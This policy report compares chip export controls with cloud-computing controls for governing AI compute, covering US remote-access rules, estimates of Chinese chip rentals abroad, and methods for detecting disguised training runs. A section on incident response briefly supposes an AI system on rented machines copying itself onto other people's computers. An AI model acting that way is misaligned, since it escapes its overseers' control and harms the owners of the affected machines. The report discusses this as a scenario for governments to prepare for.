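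Inspectors would need evidence that the owner could not falsify. Rahman and Tajdari's method works best when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the customer cannot alter the provider's readings. A company that runs its own data centre could send a regulator invented readings, or replay old ones from a harmless job. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) notes that current chips provide little information that an outsider can trust, and explores ways to detect activity from the timing of small test computations.

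Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from outside the chip by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

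They then made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest one. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the model is updated raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

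The disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, which would stretch a 90-day run to between 125 and 293 days. But the test used one chip and fairly small models. A real inspection would need tamper-proof sensors in the data centre, probably with inspectors on site. Google or Meta would have to let them in, and no American law currently requires that.

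## Choosing the stage that fits the aim

A government that wants to limit a company's computing power can often choose between blocking the company's chip purchases and restricting the computing it rents. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for advice on Chinese companies that were renting chips they could not buy. Heim and Egan replied that December. They compared the two kinds of control and concluded that cloud controls were more precise.

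They rated physical chips and cloud computing on four points. Both got a "yes" for control over which countries get access. For control over the user, they rated chips "limited" and cloud computing "possible". For control over the use, the ratings were "none at this stage" for chips and "possible" for cloud computing, and for control over later changes they were "none at this stage" and "high".

The comparison is somewhat unfair to chip controls. Heim and Egan compared what chip controls achieved in 2023 with what a know-your-customer scheme for cloud providers could achieve if one existed. Three years later, American providers still have no general know-your-customer duty, while chip controls have become more demanding.

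### How the four ratings have held up

**Country.** Control over where chips first go has held up fairly well. Heim and Egan warned that it did not extend to resale, and the scale of smuggling since has shown how much this matters. The cloud rating depended on providers checking their customers. A provider that only blocks users in China will still serve a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Until recently, most companies assumed this was legal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now considers such rentals to have been restricted since 2023, although it did not enforce the rule that way.

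**User.** A chip's resale could already require a licence, so legal control over its user did not end at the first sale. Heim and Egan thought it did, and the Megaspeed case suggests they were right about enforcement. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now makes suppliers look beyond the buyer. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how an overseas data centre checks its own customers, and a data centre's refusal to provide this information is a red flag. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a supplier also needs a licence if somebody will use the chips remotely to train or supply models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A server maker may therefore have to ask whom its customer's customers serve, and it has little protection if the answer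 is false.

The rating of "none" for chip controls at the **use** stage no longer matches the law. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. But BIS cannot see this change, so it depends on records, tips or the operator's honesty.

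Heim and Egan rated control over cloud use as "possible" because providers know how much computing each customer buys. From this, providers can judge a project's scale much better than its purpose. The remote-access rule, for example, exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. A retailer from Shenzhen could rent 5,000 H100s for such a system if the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. If the retailer quietly moved 1,000 of them to training a chatbot, it would lose the exemption, but its bill would look the same.

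**Later changes.** BIS now has some influence over chips that are already abroad. Data centres that were serving covered companies above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because the penalty affects future chips rather than installed ones, it should work on an operator that plans to expand, but it may not work on one that has already smuggled its chips into China. The "high" rating for cloud computing is technically correct, since a provider can change a customer's access at any time, but the provider still needs a reason to do so or an order from somebody with the authority to give one.

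Heim and Egan noted that features built into chips could change the ratings for control by use and for adjusting controls later. Nvidia's location reports help with control by country but would do little for either of these. Licences that expire would let a government adjust access after export, and it could learn something about a chip's use from signed records of the chip's computations. Both features remain proposals, and neither would identify a remote user.

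### Differences the ratings leave out

A cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas a chip stays with its buyer after the sale. Suppose an official wrongly approves the sale of 10,000 H100s to a front company for a military laboratory. If the chips run for five years at 40% utilisation, they will perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. If the laboratory instead rented the same chips and the provider cut it off after 30 days, it would get about 10^25 operations, one-sixtieth as many. A government can narrow this gap by attaching lasting conditions to a sale. The American deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 included strict security and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

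Cloud controls can also take effect sooner. A provider can close an account the same day, while a country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, and may have stockpiled them before the ban began. Slow rulemaking can cancel this advantage. BIS asked about rented chips in 2023 but had no rule in force until three years later. Even the 90 days it has given existing services would give a customer with about 32,500 H100s enough time to complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

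BIS also has firmer legal authority over chips than over cloud computing. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A successful legal challenge could therefore weaken the new rule's cloud provisions.

Governments can reverse policy quickly at either stage. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. The effects are harder to reverse. The government cannot recall chips that have shipped, and offering to sell again does not guarantee that buyers will return, as the H200 licences showed. A cloud provider can restore access within minutes, but cutting a customer off does not undo completed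 training. A customer that has downloaded its model can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than training required.

The two stages also give a government different information. Suppliers must send monthly reports on chips for American-owned companies in the five high-risk countries, including the destination and any additional end users. BIS could use these reports to work out how much computing a site can do, but not what computing it actually does.

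Cloud providers know how much computing each customer has used, but they may not be free to tell the government. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, say existing law prevents providers from disclosing customers' records even when they suspect misuse. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report customers linked to US adversaries. One sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, said it would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, which would be a much stronger measure than voluntary reporting.

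Totals of cloud use could be useful even without customers' names. Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region were contracting for. A sharp rise in small orders from China might mean that developers were splitting up a large job, or that they were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training.

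Manufacturers bear much of the burden of chip controls through lost sales, and lawful buyers bear some of it through delays. The main effects of cloud supervision are higher costs for providers and less privacy for customers. The remote-access rule moves part of the burden to hardware suppliers, which now have to collect information about their customers' customers. A data-centre operator may be reluctant to hand that over, especially if the supplier also sells to its competitors.

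Mistakes also have different consequences. If BIS wrongly refuses a company chips, the company may wait months for a correction and lose the project in the meantime. A cloud customer that loses access during training can usually resume from the last saved version of its model. But if the customer was running a medical service, patients and doctors would lose that service immediately. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures during an investigation, such as slowing a customer's access or limiting certain jobs.

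Finally, export law does not apply when Nvidia sells chips to a company in Texas, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new control as covering data centres outside the United States. So a government needs other powers to control compute at home. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from owners of large clusters, and emergency economic powers to deal with foreign cloud customers. It did not require cloud providers to check American customers, although the providers would be well placed to do so.

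| Difference | Chip stage | Cloud stage |
|---|---|---|
| Control by country | Good at first sale, weaker after resale | Good only if providers check who owns each customer |
| Control by user | Extends beyond the buyer in law, but relies on honest answers | Possible, but no general American duty exists |
| Control by use | Some changes of use need a licence, but are hard to detect | Scale is visible, purpose mostly hidden |
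| Later changes | Mainly through the threat to future supplies | Immediate, given a reason and legal authority |
| What one approval provides | Years of computing | Computing until the provider stops it |
| Time to take effect | Months or years | Minutes or days, once a rule exists |
| What cannot be undone | Delivery of the chips | Training that has finished |
| Information for government | Who has how much capacity, and where | How much each customer uses, if the law allows disclosure |
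| Main cost | Lost sales and delayed purchases | Compliance work and loss of privacy |
| Mistaken refusal | A delayed or lost project | Interrupted training, or a service failure |
| Reach at home | Needs powers other than export law | Can cover renters, but misses firms with their own chips |

### Keeping a rival state from large-scale training

A government with this aim should start with controls on chips. A rival state can hide what happens in its own data centres and ignore any demand to stop, so an outside power has little influence once the chips arrive. Training a leading model also takes tens of thousands of chips, and it is harder to smuggle that many than the few hundred a small laboratory might want.

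Chip controls leave open whether Chinese customers may rent computing power through the cloud. Heim and Egan opposed a blanket ban on these customers, arguing that the United States could monitor how much computing they used and cut them off if a serious danger appeared. Heim and Egan also expected American developers to build each new generation of models first and report their safety tests to the government, which would then know when to tighten the rules.

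That was a reasonable plan in 2023, but the safety reports ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the proposed checks on foreign cloud customers never took effect. Without them, unrestricted renting would give Chinese companies the computing power while Washington got little of the information that was supposed to make renting safe. For now, a government that wants to prevent large-scale training by a rival needs to restrict both chip sales and large rentals, including rentals from data centres on its own soil.

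BIS reviews applications under the remote-access rule case by case, so it could approve a rental on condition that the provider monitored the customer and reported what it found. That would be closer to Heim and Egan's approach. Congress may remove this option. Lau and colleagues describe a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving China remote access to them.

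### Finding domestic firms that train large models

Chip records are a poor way to learn which domestic firms have trained a model above a threshold. An American company with 32,500 H100s might be training a model with 10^26 operations, running a chatbot or renting the chips to fifty other firms. For developers that rent chips, the cloud provider's records would be more useful to a government.

Heim and colleagues proposed using these records to check the reports that Executive Order 14110 required from developers. Before supplying enough computing for a training run that had to be reported, a provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government. A customer that had used that much computing to train several smaller models could give the provider evidence of this to avoid a false accusation.

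Congress would probably have to authorise the scheme. The Cloud Security Act would not be enough, because it concerns customers linked to foreign adversaries. A new law could limit the checks to the largest domestic customers, which would spare most companies and make the loss of privacy easier to justify.

Companies that train on their own chips, such as Google and Meta, would have to report directly, with inspections or outside measurements to check their reports. Chip manufacturers' delivery records could also reveal a large cluster that its owner had not declared.

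### Stopping one customer's job after an incident

If an AI system on rented machines begins copying itself onto other people's computers, the cloud provider is the only outsider that can stop the job quickly, by closing the customer's account.

Providers usually cannot single out one model, but the victims' records might identify the machines responsible, and the provider could then shut down only those. Otherwise it might have to cut off the whole account, including harmless services. It should also keep the account's records, because investigators may later need to know who ran the system and for how long.

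Chip controls would be much too slow. BIS could put the customer on the Entity List, which would restrict its future supplies but leave the job running. A chip with an expiring licence would stop eventually, but with 30-day licences that could take a month.

Closing the account may not end the danger, because a customer with a copy of the model can rent machines from another provider. Providers therefore need a way to warn one another. They can act under their own terms of service, but the government's powers are less clear. Heim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have covered a dangerous model developed in the United States. If the customer owned its chips, officials would need the power to order the customer to stop.

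### Giving public researchers more computing power

A government that wants to help university researchers can subsidise chip factories or pay for computing time. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for making chips. But factories take years to build, and their owners sell to whoever will pay. A university benefits only if the extra supply eventually makes computing cheaper.

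Paying for computing time helps researchers more directly. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would offer researchers computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024. Spending the whole $2.6 billion on H100 time, at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, would keep about 9,900 chips running continuously for the six years. That is about 0.6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

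A government can also buy a supercomputer and share it. Britain committed £225 million (about $273 million at the time) to Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is roughly $50,000 per chip, which would rent one chip for 14 months at $5 an hour, or 28 months at half that price. A public machine that stays busy for several years could therefore be cheaper than renting, depending on its running costs. Cloud credits are more practical for a project that needs 500 chips for one month.

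Credits and shared machines also let the government choose which research to support. Sastry and colleagues discuss allocating computing power to favour beneficial kinds of AI. A cloud provider can limit credits to approved projects and report the hours each one used, while a factory owner has no such control over who ends up using its chips.

Credits work less well when chips are scarce, because a large programme may push up the price. Factory subsidies can increase total supply, but much too slowly for a researcher who needs computing this year. For this aim, governments should fund computing time or shared machines, and justify factory subsidies on other grounds, such as security of supply.

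### Problems that neither stage can solve

Some dangerous models need very little computing power, and widening the controls to catch them would have serious drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls, partly to protect privacy. They would also reserve compute controls for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. Governments would have to deal with less severe risks through rules on how people use AI.

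Neither stage helps much after someone has published or stolen a model that runs on a modest number of chips. An outside government also cannot supervise a rival's data centres that run on domestically made chips unless the rival agrees to inspections.

Computing records also cannot show whether a developer tested its model properly or responded well to a warning, so lawmakers have to put those duties on the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, does this. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that a revised version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

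## How chip controls shift demand to the cloud, and the reverse

A company barred from buying AI chips can often rent them instead. Suppose the US government stops a Chinese developer from buying 10,000 chips, and the developer rents 6,000 of the same kind in Malaysia. The ban has cut its computing power by 4,000 chips rather than 10,000. A limit on renting can likewise become less effective if the developer goes back to buying chips, legally or illegally.

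Renting is a good substitute for owning chips for most kinds of work. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it more than enough for training leading models, analysing intelligence and most commercial uses, but not for autonomous weapons, which need the chips themselves. Tan adds that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. A contract that long gives the customer many of the benefits of ownership, but the provider can end it.

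Trade patterns fit this account. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Other factors also contributed. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* mentions Malaysia's cheap electricity and undersea cables, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would need some machines outside China even without US controls.

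### What Chinese companies have rented

Reports that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips appeared within months of the October 2022 controls. iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company that the US blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s by March 2023, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. By 2024, specialist brokers were arranging access. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution* retells a Wall Street Journal story about a broker who persuaded investors to build 300 H100 servers in Australia, which a Beijing company then used. The servers would hold about 2,400 H100s, at eight chips each.

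The best-documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. It gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on another Wall Street Journal investigation. PC Gamer reports that Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold 32 racks of the chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. PC Gamer also suggests the chips went to China, but Tan and Tom's Hardware both place them in Indonesia, and the reported arrangement makes sense as a rental only if they stayed there.

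Tan understates what 2,300 chips can do in saying that they are enough to fine-tune a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. At 40% utilisation, 2,300 B200s could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight weeks. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about six times as many chips.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a larger deal, in which Tencent agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion to use Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia through Datasection, a Japanese provider. Tan gives the number as 15,000 B200s. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* cites a Datasection filing that lists a three-year B200 contract at $3.09 per chip-hour. At that rate 15,000 chips would cost about $1.2 billion, so the reported price looks plausible. Datasection paid $272 million for servers with 5,000 B200s.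 At that price, the hardware for 15,000 would have cost about $816 million before buildings and electricity, so Tencent was not paying an enormous premium for being unable to buy the chips.

Tencent then reportedly leased about 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for five years. Neither company has named the chips. If they were H100s, they could have performed 10^26 operations in about a month. Reuters could not immediately verify the deal, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after American officials expressed concern.

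Alibaba and ByteDance are the biggest Chinese customers in the region, and both have reportedly trained their latest language models there. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted to use the best hardware legally. DayOne runs the two largest of the sites in the Malaysian state of Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. It earns 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", probably ByteDance.

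An outsider cannot easily tell a cloud provider with one large Chinese customer from a front company that buys chips for that customer. As Tan Ai Leng reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips in Johor on Alibaba's behalf. BIS has since added Speedmatrix and Megaspeed to its Entity List over the risk of diversion.

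### How much they rent in total

A widely quoted estimate is that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's advanced computing power by about 60%. The estimate comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* uses it to argue for new legislation. It is easily confused with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips.

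King was looking for a range. The 670,000 is the bottom of it, and comes from press reports of particular rentals. For the top, King started from the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the main American chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025, and worked down:

1. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million.
2. Removing what the leading American AI companies use at cloud providers leaves about 11 million.
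3. Sorting through the buyers that Epoch AI does not identify leaves about 9 million.

Those 9 million are the chips that anybody could rent, so they are almost no help in estimating how many chips Chinese companies actually rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. It could be higher, because reporters will have missed some deals, or lower, because reported deals can fall through, as Oracle's did.

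The 60% figure is less certain than the 670,000. It implies that China otherwise has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published a month earlier, counted about 1.8 million inside China, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. The same rentals would add 37% to that total.

ChinaTalk made its own estimate of rentals by simulation. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, most importantly the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, and added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. It then drew random values from these ranges many times, adding them up each time. The median total was just over a million H100-equivalents.

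The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published another estimate in October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the estimate's absolute figures, while UA.News and The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* report slightly different percentages.

| Estimate | Published | Rented computing power, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
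|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | More than a third |
| King | May 2026 | 670,000, with a ceiling of 9 million | Would add about 60% to the rest |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | 22% to 24%, then 31% to 32% |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | 1.2 million in large clusters | A fifth of the total, a third of what can train leading models |

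ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell between April and November because its newer model puts China's total much higher. The number of rented chips did not fall. The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 predates the remote-access rule.

The agreement around one million is limited evidence that the figure is right, because these researchers rely on many of the same news reports and on Epoch AI's data. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

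In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. This was probably a mistake. During training, chips mostly exchange data with nearby chips in the same building, so the customer's distance matters little. By November, ChinaTalk was citing an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have got those chips by renting or smuggling them.

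### Whether to leave the channel open

The main argument for restricting Chinese companies' access to cloud computing is that refusing to sell China a chip achieves little if a Chinese company can train the same model on the same chip in Johor. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Tan adds that an American offer to sell China a restricted chip is a stronger bargaining tool if Chinese companies cannot rent a better one.

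Opponents reply that a renter is easier to watch than an owner. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so renting might reveal what Chinese customers are building. But providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, and the argument is weakest for data centres in third countries, where most of the renting happens. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer these data centres because Washington can see less there.

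A provider can also cut off a renter, which Tan describes as a lever that the United States can pull only once. Pulling it early would give up a threat that might matter more in a crisis. A cutoff can work quickly, as in the Oracle case, where Tencent lost a five-year lease within about six weeks of the first press report. But customers can finish training models while the United States holds the threat in reserve. Licensing rentals case by case keeps some of the leverage, because BIS can still grant or withhold approvals.

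The argument from revenue depends on who would lose the revenue. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewing contracts at prices 20% higher on average, so it could probably replace a Chinese customer. The Institute for Progress similarly argued that while demand exceeds what factories can make, selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

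Southeast Asian operators have more to lose. Natixis, an investment bank, estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or as much as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Many operators built with borrowed money. In one cost model that Natixis cites, a mostly debt-funded B200 cluster needs tenants about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. When BIS announced its rule, shares in two Malaysian data centre suppliers, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell nearly 20%, according to The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026). These losses also hurt US diplomacy, because they fall on countries whose help Washington needs against smuggling.

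China could retaliate too. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

The last argument is that access to American chips keeps Chinese companies from switching to Chinese ones. This argument is weaker because the companies don't choose freely. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Beijing told new state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips. Renting chips abroad was unrestricted at the time. The supply of good Chinese chips is also limited. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

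On balance, the case for restricting large rentals is the stronger one while cloud providers have no general duty to monitor their customers.

### CSET's advice in 2024

BIS had considered such restrictions when it asked for comments in October 2023. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, advised against them in its 2024 reply. It gave three reasons:

- The headquarters test already stopped Chinese cloud companies from buying chips for their own data centres abroad, which CSET considered the most worrying route.
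- The number of Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through American providers was "likely minimal" while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed relatively small.
- Controls would encourage foreign substitutes, speed up China's push for self-sufficiency and cost the United States its view of Chinese AI development.

The first reason has held up reasonably well. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimated that approval would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies already rented.

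CSET's premise about the size of the rental market did not hold, but CSET had attached a condition to it. In early 2024, Chinese companies had recently been able to buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good for training as the chips they could not buy. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 240,000 in total. The rental market may therefore still have been small, although iFlytek's case shows that it existed, and nobody has a good estimate for that year. Nvidia then released its Blackwell chips, which widened the performance gap and made renting far more attractive. CSET was right about what would drive demand, but its advice needed revisiting once the gap grew.

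CSET also addressed a question about American cloud providers. Controls limited to those providers would have covered Oracle, but not INF Tech's supplier in Indonesia or Tencent's in Japan.

### Where demand goes when renting gets harder

Under the remote-access rule, supplying chips for rental in third countries now requires a licence if the chips exceed the rule's threshold. Sources from before 19 November 2026 generally describe such rentals as legal, which is no longer a safe description. Tan called them "perfectly legal" in May, and the Financial Times described the Oracle lease the same way in September. WilmerHale describes the earlier legal position as "less settled" rather than clearly lawful.

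The effect on China depends mostly on how much of the demand moves elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule actually stops would delay China's growth in large clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented computing power to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay to Chinese models would probably be shorter, because their developers can learn from the outputs of American models. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead in training compute at about 16 to 1, yet estimates that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind.

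Now that it is harder to rent Blackwells openly, companies have more reason to buy them unlawfully from smugglers. Open rental never stopped smuggling, however. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers years in which Chinese companies could also rent. Companies might instead keep renting through intermediaries that hide their identity, which would be cheaper than moving servers across a border.

**Buying chips lawfully** could in principle replace much of the computing power that the rule takes away. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than King's count of rentals, but none had shipped. If they had arrived, the rule would partly have moved computing power from Malaysia to China, where American officials can see even less of it. Even the H200s among the approved chips are weaker than the Blackwells that companies can rent.

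Chinese chipmakers should gain customers, and investors expect them to. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, rose 7% while other Chinese technology shares fell. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told The Standard that losing remote access would cause a severe short-term shortage but would be a "massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". The shortage could last a while, because replacing 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents would take more than a year of Huawei's entire output at its 2026 rate, and Huawei already has buyers for its chips. The same rule tightened checks on foreign factories, and ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, which design their own chips.

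**Renting in other countries** is of limited help to Chinese companies, because the rule applies everywhere outside the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, has reportedly looked for capacity in Europe, and Nvidia now requires its partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients. Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's requirement, but that would be more than six times the BIS threshold.

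**Renting inside the United States** is the alternative most awkward for Washington. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* confirms that Chinese companies can still lease data centres there. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones. There is little evidence so far of how many have done this, and fear of surveillance may deter some. American agencies could more easily watch those that did move, but the companies would keep their computing power. Export law also gives BIS few means of stopping them. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the position.

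## Writing one rule for chips and rented computing

Export law mostly covers things that cross a border. When a Chinese company rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there and only data travels. For many years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that its regulations did not cover this kind of service. To write a single rule for chips and rented computing, regulators therefore have to find a way around that view, or Congress has to change the law.

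### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a cloud company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export rules applied to the computing power it supplied to customers. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, because the company was not sending its customers any goods, software or technology. The company also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer took the results abroad, the provider would not normally count as the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that BIS had left the burden of compliance on cloud users rather than providers.

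BIS made some exceptions. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer would be exporting them. An American provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, or build missiles in certain countries, because that restriction covers services as well as goods. But the company had told BIS that it could not see which programs its customers were running, so it would seldom have known about such uses.

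The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The opinion considered foreign governments that used restricted encryption software on an American server. BIS found no export of software, because the software stayed in the United States while the users sent data to the server and got the processed data back.

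BIS based these opinions on the wording of the law, so it could not easily drop them when AI chips became important. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* explains that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of a "commodity, software or technology". Computing time is hard to fit into that list. The US government has since tried putting conditions on chip sales, asking Congress for more power, and treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer of the chip.

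### Conditions on the sale of chips

Selling a chip to a foreign data centre is clearly an export, so BIS can make the buyer promise not to rent the chip to certain customers. BIS already had a similar rule in 2009, which let exporters send some computers abroad without a licence provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely.

BIS decided that this condition still applied if the buyer used the computers to provide a cloud service. But it made an exception for services that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. That exception covered the usual kind of cloud computing. Tracking customers' use is easier with AI chips today, because a provider that bills by the chip-hour has to know how many chips each customer is using.

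The most ambitious set of conditions was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence to sell an advanced chip anywhere in the world, with several exceptions. One was for companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, if their ultimate parent companies were also from the partner countries or the United States.

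To use this exception, the buyer had to certify that it would not rent any company from outside the group enough raw computing power to train a leading AI model without BIS's permission. Indian, Brazilian and Chinese customers would all have counted as outsiders. The restriction therefore covered many more nationalities than the remote-access rule of November 2026 does, but it applied only to very large rentals. The Diffusion Rule placed no new limits on the use of finished models through applications.

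BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well the certificates would work. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested against the rule.

BIS issued narrower guidance instead. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies and the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The National Law Review adds that the guidance pointed exporters to data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about 8,000 H100s. A seller could follow the guidance and still supply a data centre that trained commercial models for Chinese customers.

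BIS still attaches conditions to chip sales. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s, for example, Chinese buyers must screen remote users. But a condition covers only chips sold after BIS writes it, and BIS still has to find out whether the buyer is complying.

### New powers from Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal problem by adding remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Act would not restrict any rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

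The House and Senate versions differ on which services BIS could regulate. IAPS explains that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing power. A Chinese developer could avoid the controls by training a model on a managed platform that used the same chips. IAPS therefore recommends adding platform as a service (PaaS), including any managed service that lets customers train, fine-tune or run AI models.

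The House definition appears broad enough to include finished applications. That could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models, as well as to the chips that run them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or release them to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models, but IAPS considers it unclear whether existing law covers people who only use a model remotely. Congress could settle that question in the same bill, but that would give the executive branch power over a very large range of ordinary software.

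The Senate text also lists fewer countries than the remote-access rule, covering only China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

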